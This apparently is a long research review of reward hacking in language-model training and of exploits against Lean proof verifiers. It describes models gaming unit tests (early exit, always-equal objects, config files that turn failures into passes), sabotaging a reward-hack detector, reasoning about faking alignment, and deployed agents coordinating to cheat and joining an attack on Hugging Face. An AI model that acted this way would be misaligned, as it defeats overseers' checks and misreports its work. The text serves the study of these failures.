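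Model families differ even in how training on some exploits affects their use of others. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a library of programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit. After training on some of these exploits, Qwen models used the others more often only when asked to hack. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models did so whether or not they were asked.

### Behavior where there is no verifier to fool

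The strongest evidence of wider spread comes from Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic told a pretrained model about three ways to cheat on programming tests, either in synthetic documents added to its training data or in its prompt. A program can end the test run early and report success, return an object that compares equal to anything, or add a configuration file that changes failures into passes. Anthropic then trained the model with reinforcement learning on programming environments from its own production training, which it chose because these exploits worked there.

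The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, its scores worsened on all six tests of misaligned behavior, although the training had rewarded none of that behavior:

- When asked to help build a tool for detecting reward hacking, the model tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts.
- When simply asked about its goals, it reasoned about pretending to be aligned in 50% of its responses.
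- It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals of its own.

Researchers call this emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behavior produces other, often worse, kinds. These evaluations included no unit tests, so a habit of fooling unit tests can't explain the results. The synthetic documents alone did not cause the change either.

Anthropic found three effective mitigations. The first was to stop the model from cheating, which prevented the spread. The second was to make safety training more varied. Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts made the model behave well in chats, but it remained misaligned on tasks where it acted over many steps with tools, and the more varied training helped there. The third was inoculation prompting, in which Anthropic told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. This one-line change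 to the prompt cut misalignment by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated in over 99% of cases.

Experiments with open models have found weaker evidence of spread. Olmo models trained with the same three exploits learned to cheat reliably, but the misalignment that followed varied widely between runs and appeared mostly on one or two of the tests. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, trained on a much more varied set of hackable programming tasks and never told about the exploits, cheated more on new tasks but showed almost no new misalignment on Anthropic's tests. Nobody has established why the results differ, since the experiments used different models, planted documents and varieties of exploits. Anthropic's result therefore shows that severe spread can happen under realistic training, but not how likely it is with an arbitrary model and verifier.

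### What remains after developers fix the verifier

If repairing the verifier immediately removed a model's disposition to cheat, developers could correct their mistakes late. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) tested whether it does in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, by measuring a model's knowledge about cheating separately from how often it cheats.

They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems whose tests could be passed using the three exploits in Anthropic's study. At intervals they showed the model fixed programs and asked whether each was correct, whether it would pass the tests, and, if it was wrong, what would make it pass. Other models graded the replies. The model became able to judge correctness at about step 27 of training, to predict test results at about step 47, and to explain exploits at about step 103. It began cheating regularly, in at least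 a quarter of outputs, only at about step 164.

At step 180, when the model cheated in 40% of outputs, Beigi and colleagues made copies and continued training each with a different reward. In the copy trained with a correct reward, cheating fell to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%. But this copy could still explain the exploits almost as well as before, scoring about 0.73 out of 1. When the leaky tests returned after 80 steps, it took 22 steps to cheat in more than a quarter of outputs again, compared with 164 the first time. A copy trained on random rewards lost most of its ability to explain the exploits, scoring about 0.15.

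A model can explain an exploit without being disposed to use it, and one that cheats 3% of the time has mostly stopped. The remaining 3% may also be part of why the cheating returned so quickly. With 16 outputs per group, as in DeepSeek's training, a 3% rate puts at least one exploit in 39% of groups, so GRPO can start reinforcing exploits immediately. Either way, a low rate of cheating after a repair doesn't mean that the model is back where it started, and a later leak could bring the behavior back much faster than it first developed.

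The model also adapted when Beigi and colleagues blocked only two of the three exploits. It switched to the third, using it in 49% to 61% of outputs within 60 steps. Blocking exploits one at a time during training can therefore redirect cheating instead of ending it.

### Instructions not to cheat

A model can learn to cheat during training even when its prompt forbids it, if cheating still earns reward. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on hard programming problems with prompts that described the same three exploits. The prompts ranged from asking the models to cheat to forbidding it. Prompts that forbade cheating delayed it and made it less common, but all four models still learned it. Under these prompts, the models' written reasoning often left out the exploit or presented it as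 legitimate. One model could still identify the exploits as reward hacks when asked, but described its own use of them as a way of preventing reward hacking.

Khalifa and colleagues had more success with prohibitions, which kept cheating below 20%, but with the stricter wording, the share of problems the model really solved fell to zero. Reducing the reward for detected cheating worked better. Real success kept improving, and the largest penalty also cut cheating on HumanEval from 38% to 15%. Removing the cheating examples before the imitation stage worked best, with cheating staying near zero throughout reinforcement learning.

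Instructions given after training can reduce cheating, but they don't always eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 released models 23 cybersecurity tasks. A strict prompt that listed forbidden behavior and threatened automatic failure cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still got some passes by cheating, and in four the prompts sometimes increased it.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks. The seven agents tested cheated in 20.8% to 76.1% of cases, and adding a prompt that stressed valid methods lowered cheating by only about 6 percentage points. Some of the shortcuts involved test data that overlapped with the training data. An agent that doesn't notice an overlap can't obey an instruction to avoid it, so part of the gap between the two studies may reflect carelessness more than defiance.

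### Inoculation prompting and its limits

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) developed the method of changing training prompts to ask for the unwanted behavior, such as code that works only on the given tests. In four settings, models then learned less of that behavior without losing much of the intended skill. Prompts that produced more of the behavior before training were also better at keeping models from learning it.

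That pattern may arise because the prompt leaves less for training to change. Suppose a model cheats 1% of the time with an ordinary prompt and 60% when the prompt asks for it. With the second prompt, it already earns most of the reward available from cheating, so training would do less to change how it behaves without the request. Permission may also change what the cheating implies, because the model is then following instructions rather than disobeying its user.

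This protection can fail under some prompts. In a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), models trained on insecure code with a prompt that called them malicious and evil behaved well by default. But a later prompt saying "You are evil" easily brought the misalignment back, and prompts about writing insecure or even secure code sometimes did too.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in other remedies. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. On standard questions, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. This rose to 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer formatted as a Python string, which resembled the insecure code. Such cues could still trigger misalignment after further training on as many as 10,000 harmless conversations. In models trained with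 inoculation prompting, a prompt worded like the inoculation prompt could trigger misalignment even if it meant the opposite.

These experiments trained models by imitation, and the effect was smaller when the model trained on its own outputs or when the examples included reasoning. Reinforcement learning usually has both features, so the effect may be smaller in Anthropic's use of inoculation. Still, good behavior on ordinary questions can't rule out a disposition that appears only in settings like those used in training, so developers have to test in those settings as well to find out whether an exploit has spread.

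### Does the model have to understand that it is cheating?

Inoculation prompting also supports a narrower view of the danger, that accepted errors spread to other behavior only if the model understands them as cheating. The model in Anthropic's experiment cheated almost all the time with or without permission, and the same verifier rewarded it. Permission changed the meaning of the act, and misalignment fell by at least three quarters. On this view, the buggy programs in Zhang's study would be harmless outside their own tasks.

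Beigi and colleagues report that, across checkpoints of their models, the ability to recognize and explain exploits accounted for 77% of the variation in misaligned answers to questions unrelated to programming. This ability rose about 45 steps before the misalignment did. But many things change together over a training run, and one can rise before another without causing it.

The same study suggests that a model may begin using an exploit by mistake and learn to recognize it as an exploit later in training. At step 40, the model described 82% of a fixed set of cheating programs as correct. By step 200, it described only 14% as correct and 74% as wrong. In one example, it first explained the always-equal object as a way to ensure equality, later wrote that it was unsure whether this counted, and finally wrote that the object did not solve the problem but would pass the tests.

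Understanding alone doesn't seem to be enough to make an exploit spread widely either. GPT-OSS-120B often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning without becoming misaligned elsewhere. This remained true when a prompt during training condemned cheating as a sign of a broken model, although the view predicts that cheating despite such a prompt should spread more. The view is plausible for the errors that weak unit tests let through, but nobody has tested it directly by training matched models on accepted errors that differ only in whether the model recognizes them.

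### Whether reward becomes the goal

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that training a model with reward need not give it the goal of getting reward. Reward strengthens whatever computations produced the output, which can happen without the model ever representing the reward. A model that cheats on many tasks may therefore not be pursuing reward. If it was rewarded for the always-equal object, it might have learned only to write that object whenever a task calls for a Python function.

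A model that learned the exploit as a habit could keep using it after the verifier is gone, because nothing in the habit refers to tests. A model that pursued reward would have no reason to use the exploit where nothing rewards it, but would search for a new one if developers repaired the tests. Neither account fits the sabotage in Anthropic's experiment very well, since damaging a detection tool earned the model no reward and did not resemble its exploits. A broader change in how the model behaves as an assistant fits better, and reward could have strengthened that change, too, without becoming the model's goal.

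Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B behaved more as though they had learned a set of tricks. They exploited tasks similar to those in training, but on unfamiliar ones they often tried one idea and stopped, even when a little exploration would have revealed an easy exploit. Other evidence suggests that models can learn to pursue reward itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) used synthetic documents to give copies of a model opposite beliefs about which coding style a grader prefers, then compared the code they wrote. Reinforcement learning that rewarded hacking made models more sensitive to these beliefs for all three style features tested. This is compatible with Turner's argument, which is only that reward need not become the goal.

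### Deployed models

Released models cheat at very different rates. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with a scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Frequent cheating is clearly avoidable, but we can't tell from these rates whether training on leaky verifiers caused it.

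In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, read the agents' reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. The agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

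That looks like a strong interest in the score, but the investigation does not attribute it to training. It dealt almost entirely with the agents' behavior between July 7 and 13 and did not cover events in training. In a wider review, METR (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them or appear to. METR knew of no cases outside artificial scenarios in which agents took egregious actions to gain long-term power. So far, the cheating seen in use resembles the spread to neighboring tasks in Countdown more than the hostile goals in Anthropic's experiment.

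Developers who only filter can still inherit the problem, because they usually start with a generator someone else trained. If that generator cheats in 62.8% of its attempts at a task, the bound on best-of-n is uninformative with as few as two draws.

A generator can also pick up exploits from examples in its context, without any change to its weights. Hu and colleagues showed models programs that a cheating model had written for other tasks, all of which had passed leaky tests. After seeing ten of these programs, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 84.9% of its submissions and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. The cheating model had been prepared with documents about exploits and with reinforcement learning. Programs from models that had missed one or both of these stages had almost no such effect.

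## Proof assistants as a source of reward

If a robust enough verifier makes training safe, proof assistants should provide the clearest example. Lean rejects a proof with a gap, however persuasive, so a generator can't earn reward by sounding right. Lean's core has been mostly reliable, but the programs and formal statements around it have caused more trouble.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as a term of that type, roughly a program that must return a specified kind of result. For example, a proof of "if P and Q are true, then Q and P are true" is a function that takes a pair, consisting of a proof of P and a proof of Q, and returns the pair in the opposite order. Lean would reject a function that returned the pair unchanged, because it would have the wrong type.

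People and models rarely write such terms directly. Checking usually goes as follows:

1. The source text states a theorem and gives a series of tactics, which are commands such as "simplify" or "use induction".
2. Lean's front end runs the tactics and builds a complete proof term, a process called elaboration.
3. The kernel, a much smaller program, checks that the term has the type stated in the theorem. If it does, Lean adds the theorem to its environment, the store of results that later proofs can use.

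With this design, nobody has to trust the tactics, because the kernel should reject any bad term they build. But the kernel has to be sound, meaning that it accepts no proof of a false statement. A single bug that let a generator prove False, Lean's name for a statement that never holds, would let it prove every theorem it was given, because any statement follows from a contradiction. The kernel would then accept the same error on every task, which is the kind of error that Li and colleagues found hardest for training to suppress.

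Even with a sound kernel, a reward for a proof can be wrong in four other ways:

- The formal statement may not say what its author meant. In Lean's natural numbers, 0 − 1 is 0, so the harmless-looking claim that *n* − 1 + 1 = *n* is false when *n* is 0.
- The proof may rely on extra axioms. Most Lean proofs use at most three standard ones. The placeholder "sorry", which lets people leave a gap and come back to it, counts as a further axiom that proves anything.
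- The program that runs Lean may misread the result, for example by treating the absence of an error message as success.
- The theorem proved may differ from the one requested. A submission can redefine a symbol so that the same text has a different meaning.

*AIProver* (2026) describes a system that translates ordinary proofs into Lean and divides the checking in a similar way. Lean certifies that the result has the right type and contains no placeholders, and a separate judge checks the system's other two requirements.

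### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is the best evidence that training on reward from Lean can work. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as an agent inspired by AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself. AlphaProof instead learns by trying to prove theorems. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, gives AlphaProof's size as 3 billion parameters.

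Training with a proof assistant requires far more formal problems than people have written. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that a version of the Gemini language model translated about a million ordinary math problems into Lean. Nature Asia's press summary says this produced 80 million formal statements, or about 80 per original problem if both figures describe the same set.

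For each statement, AlphaProof searches for a proof or a disproof one step at a time. Lean checks the steps, and each verified proof reinforces the network that suggested the steps. The improved network can then solve harder problems, which provide new training examples. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that as training continued, AlphaProof also needed fewer search steps for problems it could already solve, which is direct evidence of amortization.

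For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trains again at test time. It generates millions of variants of the problem, such as special cases or related claims, and trains on them with the same Lean reward. It can learn from proving easier variants before it can prove the original. Nobody has to solve the variants in advance, because Lean can check a proof without an answer key.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, bringing Google DeepMind's score to 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have two 4.5-hour sessions.

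People had translated the contest problems into Lean by hand. Lean also didn't supply the answers to questions such as "find all pairs with this property". According to a passage quoted in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (Wieser, 2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro generated hundreds of candidate answers, and the right one was among them for every such problem. This step needs some care, because Lean would also accept "all pairs with this property", which is provably correct but only restates the question.

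Two expert mathematicians gave all the solutions full marks, so AlphaProof learned at least some real mathematical ability from Lean's reward. Their grading doesn't rule out exploits elsewhere in training, where no expert checked the proofs.

### When the formal statement is wrong

An automatic translator that converts a million problems into Lean will get many of them wrong. AlphaProof wastes some training effort on the odd or trivial problems that result, but it doesn't learn false mathematics from them. If Lean accepts a proof of a mistranslated statement, the proof is still valid for that statement, and if the statement is false, AlphaProof can still earn a reward for disproving it. A mistranslation becomes serious when someone presents the proof as a solution to the original problem.

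*Formal Conjectures* provides the best data on these errors, called misformalizations. It is a collection of 7,559 statements in Lean, of which 1,642 are open research conjectures. Contributors have fixed 291 misformalizations so far, and the paper sorts them by origin:

- In a translation error, the original text is clear but the Lean version is wrong.
- In an underspecified problem, the original leaves out a detail that readers are expected to fill in, such as the exclusion of trivial cases.
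- In a source error, the original text itself doesn't say what was intended.

The two most common types, together 83% of the total, were translation errors. Errors in the other two groups can be harder to fix because a Lean expert may not know the subject well enough. Attempts to formalize Erdős Problem 978, for example, showed that the published question needed several extra conditions.

AlphaProof regularly tries to prove or disprove statements in the collection, and its successes mainly reveal misformalizations. This can happen even when nearly all the statements are right. Suppose 30 of 1,000 open conjectures are misformalized, and a system settles half of those but only 1% of the others. Of the roughly 25 solutions it reports, 15 will be for the wrong problem, or about 60%, although only 3% of the statements were misformalized. Stroebl and colleagues found the same effect with unit tests.

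Misformalized problems affect both filters and trained generators, and training may make the problem somewhat worse by teaching a generator to look for contradictory assumptions. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a theorem-proving model from DeepSeek, proved a misformalized problem in miniF2F, a standard set of competition problems, by showing that its assumptions contradicted each other. Looking for contradictions is a legitimate skill, though, and when the assumptions are consistent, the search finds nothing and does no harm.

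Reviewers can use the same skill to find bad statements. *ProofGate*, an audit of published Lean proofs, separately checks whether the proof is genuine, whether the statement matches the original, and whether the problem is vacuous. One of its checks looks for counterexamples. *Formal Conjectures* also includes 2,752 simple test and supporting statements, over a third of the total, to catch definitions that behave unexpectedly.

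The safest statements are those that people wrote and reviewed before anyone had a proof. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow used the collection's existing statement, changing only technical details such as imports and notation. Other researchers used existing statements to confirm a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution to the Hopf problem, two major questions in geometry. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that AlphaProof Nexus, a newer system that has gone well beyond contest problems, solved 9 of 353 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and 44 of 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of integer sequences.

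### DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and the proof that the kernel never checked

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao et al., April 2025) describes a model trained with GRPO on a reward of 1 for a verified Lean proof and 0 otherwise. Each round used 256 problems, with 32 attempts per problem. The largest version, with 671 billion parameters, solved 88.9% of the miniF2F test problems within 8,192 attempts per problem. It also solved 49 of 658 problems from PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems.

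A much smaller version, with 7 billion parameters, solved 13 PutnamBench problems that the large model could not. Ren and colleagues noticed that the smaller model often used a technique involving the sizes of finite sets, which the large model never used. They presented this as a skill discovered through reinforcement learning and published two examples.

Within a day, Lean users were questioning DeepSeek's proofs in *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, 2025), a discussion on Zulip, the Lean community's chat server. Both examples used a command that searches the library for a helpful result and leaves a placeholder if the search fails. Nothing else in either proof established the difficult step. *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* (Rute, 2025) summarizes what the users worked out over the next few days. In the old Lean version that DeepSeek used, the command could interact with certain types so that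 the front end reported no placeholder, never sent the theorem to the kernel, and never added it to the environment. DeepSeek's program apparently relied on Lean's messages, so it counted the proof as correct when no error or placeholder was reported.

The kernel had no part in this error. Its soundness gave no protection because the reward didn't depend on whether it had accepted the theorem. Some of the usual checks would have missed the problem too:

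| Check | Would it have caught the false proofs? |
|---|---|
| Building the file and looking for errors | No |
| Rechecking the stored theorems with the kernel | No, because these theorems were never stored |
| Asking which axioms the theorem uses | Yes, because Lean replies that no such theorem exists |
| Comparing the submission with a reference file | Yes, because the theorem is missing |

While investigating, a Lean user found a different bug in a newer version. The bug could make the axiom check miss a placeholder, although that version did report an error. A program therefore needs to combine several of these checks.

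How much of the model's success was false? Users confirmed one bad proof among 439 released miniF2F solutions, and it was in the validation set, so it didn't affect the 88.9% test score. PutnamBench looks worse for the small model. The paper tested each model in two modes, with and without written reasoning, and these are the results with 1,024 attempts per problem:

| Model | ProofNet (university textbook problems) | PutnamBench |
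|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, no reasoning | 24.7% | 23 of 658 |
| 7 billion, reasoning | 29.6% | 11 of 658 |
| 671 billion, no reasoning | 31.2% | 16 of 658 |
| 671 billion, reasoning | 37.1% | 49 of 658 |

The setup that scored lowest on ProofNet came second on PutnamBench, where it relied on the suspect technique. A score that breaks the usual pattern is a reason to read the outputs, but we can't infer from it how many of the 23 proofs were false.

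The evidence that the model learned the exploit from its reward is strong but circumstantial. One user first thought the failure was a coincidence, but changed his mind after seeing that the odd technique helped trigger the bug. GRPO would have heavily reinforced a proof that used the exploit whenever it was the only one in its group of 32 to pass. But Rute pointed out that nobody had seen the model's reasoning, so the model may have treated the step as legitimate. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, said in March 2026 that AI systems in training sometimes try to cheat the checker, which suggests that DeepSeek's case was not unique.

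### Would better checking have been enough?

Lean users disagreed about what to conclude. In *A more robust RL pipeline?* (2025), GasStationManager argued that checkers will always contain bugs and that training rewards a model for finding them without alerting anyone. Rute replied that the part of the system open to attack can be very small if developers rely on a heavily inspected kernel, standard axioms and a comparison with the original statement. On that view, most of the problems came from trusting the front end.

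GasStationManager proposed planting false theorems among the training problems as canaries. Any accepted proof of one would reveal a bug. This takes little extra work, but it may reveal a bug late. If 1% of attempts are on canaries and the model uses an exploit equally often on every problem, an average of 99 exploits will earn reward before the first one on a canary. Rute also doubted that a language model would try to prove a blatantly false theorem. And if developers discard models that exploit bugs on canaries, they may select for models that avoid canaries.

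Another suggestion was to have a language model read each proof without access to Lean. GasStationManager tried this with OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Both spotted the failed search command in DeepSeek's false miniF2F proof, but they also rejected a valid proof because they couldn't follow its densely chained tactics. Such a model might be useful for flagging suspect proofs, but using it as a source of reward would bring back the weaknesses of judges.

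Rute proposed using a fast checker for training and a more rigorous one for final results. That works well for a filter. A proof is a permanent record, so anyone can recheck it after finding a bug in the checker and withdraw it if it fails. Rechecking takes some work, since 73 of DeepSeek's 439 miniF2F proofs failed in a newer version of Lean, mostly because library results had been renamed. But a rigorous check at the end can't remove what the generator learned from the fast checker's mistakes. Beigi and colleagues found that even after training with a correct reward, a model returned to cheating much faster than it had first learned to. GasStationManager therefore recommended using the safest available checking during training itself, even though it is slower.

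### Soundness bugs in 2026

DeepSeek's model bypassed the kernel. In 2026 people began using AI to find errors in kernels themselves, and by March AI-led searches for soundness bugs were under way in both Lean and Rocq, another proof assistant.

On July 22, Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker could use the bug to prove False, but only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.1*, 2026). Lean lets a proof file run almost any code during elaboration, so an attacker already had cruder ways to cheat. The bug did not affect Comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

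A more serious case followed three days later, when Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Kumar's proof contained no placeholders, and it passed both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent checker written in a different programming language.

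It was still false. De Moura explains in a postmortem, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, that the proof used two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel skipped a check on part of a complicated type definition. The nanoda checker did look at that part, but the version Kumar used had its own bug, and he had built the proof so that nanoda would wrongly accept the part Lean skipped. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug about a week before anyone reported Lean's. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the Lean bug to a short proof of False, and Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after his report. According to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the Lean bug worked even against Comparator.

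Kumar built the proof deliberately, not through a training run. It shows that a person with a capable model could find the combination, but not that a generator rewarded by Lean would have found it. Kumar thought the timing of the two bugs was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that both bugs surfaced at about the same time because models had become strong enough to find them.

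An August release, *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), made the kernel reject another group of definitions that its checks could miss. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed a false proof that Lean displayed as correct. The security company had found the flaw in a basic function for handling text while using GPT-5.6 to review code, and it stressed that the kernel was not at fault. People have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, as Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out, so Lean isn't unusually fragile.

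### What a second checker adds

Combining checkers, as MaxProof does with its three verifiers, is very effective if their errors are independent and the generator isn't optimized to exploit them. If two such checkers each wrongly accept one output in 10,000, both will wrongly accept only one in 100 million. A training run of 5.3 million outputs, like DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, would have about a 5% chance of producing even one such output.

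An attacker who deliberately searches for flaws and can test each checker separately needs about 10,000 attempts to find the first flaw and another 10,000 to find the second. If both flaws fit into one proof, the total is about 20,000 attempts instead of 100 million. Kumar's proof combined flaws in this way.

Training falls between the two. If the generator gets reward only when both checkers accept, an output that exploits only one of them gets nothing, so training doesn't directly reinforce a partial exploit. If the developers give partial credit for passing each checker, the generator can learn the two exploits separately, much as the attacker does. They should therefore reward only proofs that every checker accepts. This protection weakens if the generator can run the checkers itself or has learned about their flaws from bug reports in its training data.

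The calculation also assumes that the flaws are unrelated. Lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean itself, shared the July 28 bug because the relevant part was a direct port of the official kernel's code, so adding it would not have helped. An up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected Kumar's proof, so a second checker can still help a great deal if its developers wrote it independently and its users keep it current.

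### A bet on expert scrutiny

In September 2026, two specialists in formal methods bet $256 on whether a false proof would soon fool experts. To win, the pessimist needs someone to publish a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator within a year. At least two experienced Lean programmers must examine and discuss the proof, and the flaw must then take at least 48 hours to discover. It can be a subtly wrong statement or a bug in Lean. The loser will donate to a charity of the winner's choice.

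Both expect more soundness bugs and expect some AI systems to exploit them. They disagree about how hard it is to detect a false proof. The pessimist, who has worked in security as well as formal methods, argues that AI companies have strong financial reasons to train on Lean and that reinforcement learning regularly produces models that cheat. The pessimist adds that security can never be guaranteed and that people are bad at spotting well-disguised code. The pessimist also notes that OpenAI has reported soundness bugs to Lean's developers, and that it is unclear whether reward hacking, rather than deliberate searching, uncovered some of them.

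The optimist writes and reviews code that extends Lean, and argues that exploits are brittle. The tools that let an attacker manipulate Lean also let defenders inspect a proof in many ways, and an exploit has to look normal in all of them. The false Collatz proof failed one such test, because its malformed definition produced an error when written as ordinary Lean source instead of being sent straight to the kernel. Code that tampers with Lean also tends to use a few distinctive commands that reviewers know to look for. The optimist worries most that a model can hide a small exploit in millions of lines.

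Comparator limits what reaches the reviewer by running the untrusted proof in a sandbox and exporting the result as plain data that can't execute code. It then compares the exported theorem with a trusted copy of the statement. This blocks attacks that tamper with the front end, but Comparator still depends on a sound kernel and a correct statement. The Lean Language Reference notes that some of the 2026 kernel bugs survive the export, and that users need an external checker such as nanoda to catch them.

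Other defenses are still in progress. Lean4lean's developers are trying to prove their kernel correct, but they haven't finished the part for the complicated type definitions behind the Collatz bug. Another project translates such definitions into simpler ones that a simpler, verified kernel could check. Lean's developers could also run proofs through many independent kernels at once, so an attacker would have to find a flaw in each.

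The Collatz proof is modest evidence for the optimist, because reviewers, including AI models, could spot the cheat. But the bet covers only proofs important enough for experts to study. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's training produced 8,192 attempts per round, far too many for people to read. During training, an exploit earns reward if it passes the automatic checks. The false proofs in DeepSeek's paper contained a visibly suspicious command, which readers noticed within a day, but the training was already over.

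## Setups that lie between filtering and training

So far, a developer either leaves the generator alone or trains it on the verifier's verdicts. Many working systems do something in between. This table orders them by where they store the influence of past verdicts:

| Where the influence is stored | Typical method | What remains when the task is over |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Best-of-n | The chosen output |
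| The prompt | Showing the model its earlier attempts and scores | Nothing, once the developer clears the prompt |
| A population of candidates | Evolutionary program search | A collection of high-scoring programs |
| Training data | Fine-tuning on accepted outputs | A dataset, and every model trained on it |
| Weights | Reinforcement learning | A changed generator |

The usual contrast between filtering and training covers both how much more common an exploit can become and how long it lasts. One round of best-of-n limits both, unlike reinforcement learning, which limits neither. Systems in between often limit only one of them.

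### Selection in rounds

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, the program-search systems from Google DeepMind, never change the language model's weights. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, describe how they work:

1. The user supplies a few simple programs and an evaluator, which is code that runs a program and gives it a numerical score.
2. The system picks some of the better-scoring programs and shows them to the language model.
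3. The model writes modified versions.
4. The evaluator scores the new versions.
5. The best of them join the population and serve as parents in later rounds.

*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) gives a simple example. A program proposes centers for a set of circles, and the evaluator scores it by the radius they allow. FunSearch evolves a single function of up to 20 lines and uses millions of samples from the model. AlphaEvolve evolves whole files, up to hundreds of lines long, and thousands of samples are enough.

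One round of best-of-n makes no output more than *n* times likelier. Over several rounds, that limit multiplies. Suppose the system draws *n* programs per round and builds each round on the previous winner. For a particular chain of winners *y*₁, …, *y*ₖ,

P(the system follows the chain) ≤ *n* *p*(*y*₁) × *n* *p*(*y*₂ | *y*₁) × … × *n* *p*(*y*ₖ | *y*ₖ₋₁)

The right side is *n*^*k* times the chance of the same chain with one draw per round and no selection.

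Suppose an exploit needs three edits, each of which the model makes in 1% of its draws. It makes all three in one draw per million, so best-of-300 returns the exploit at most 0.03% of the time. If the 300 draws are instead split into three rounds of 100, and each edit is enough to win its round, the chance of finding each edit is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. The chance of finding all three in turn is then about 25%, roughly 850 times as high as with best-of-300.

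Real improvements that take three steps benefit equally, which is why the method works. Both depend on partial credit. If the verifier gave no points until all three edits were in place, the first two rounds would make no progress. Users of these systems want partial credit because the search needs intermediate scores to guide it. Georgiev and colleagues found that continuous scores sometimes guided AlphaEvolve better than counting successes did.

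The bound also counts only the programs that the language model writes. In AlphaEvolve's search mode, each program is itself a search algorithm. It has perhaps 100 seconds to improve on the best mathematical object found so far, and it may try millions of objects in that time. An ordinary search program can therefore find a flaw in the score.

### Exploits found by selection

Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and found what they call a "cheating phenomenon". One source was evaluators that checked a condition only at separate points when it had to hold for the whole function. A function that has to be positive everywhere can pass such a check and still be negative between the points. Another source was unreliable answers from cheap language models used in the setup.

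*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes a three-month study in which 11 mathematicians ran over 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments. Reward hacking was frequent. In one case, the system created a new type of list and redefined its length, much like creating an object that compares equal to anything. Before each search began, a language model reviewed the setup for known weaknesses. This caught common problems, but new exploits still emerged during the runs.

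Similar failures occurred in a search for rules that decide which parts of a text a language model keeps in its working memory. According to *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), the evaluator did not check whether the number of items kept matched the memory budget. The search software also did not enforce the markers showing which code the model was allowed to change. The researchers added the missing check, corrected two evolved programs and tested them again. In a longer run, they rejected the program from iteration 1264 as another hack and reported the one from iteration 1073 instead.

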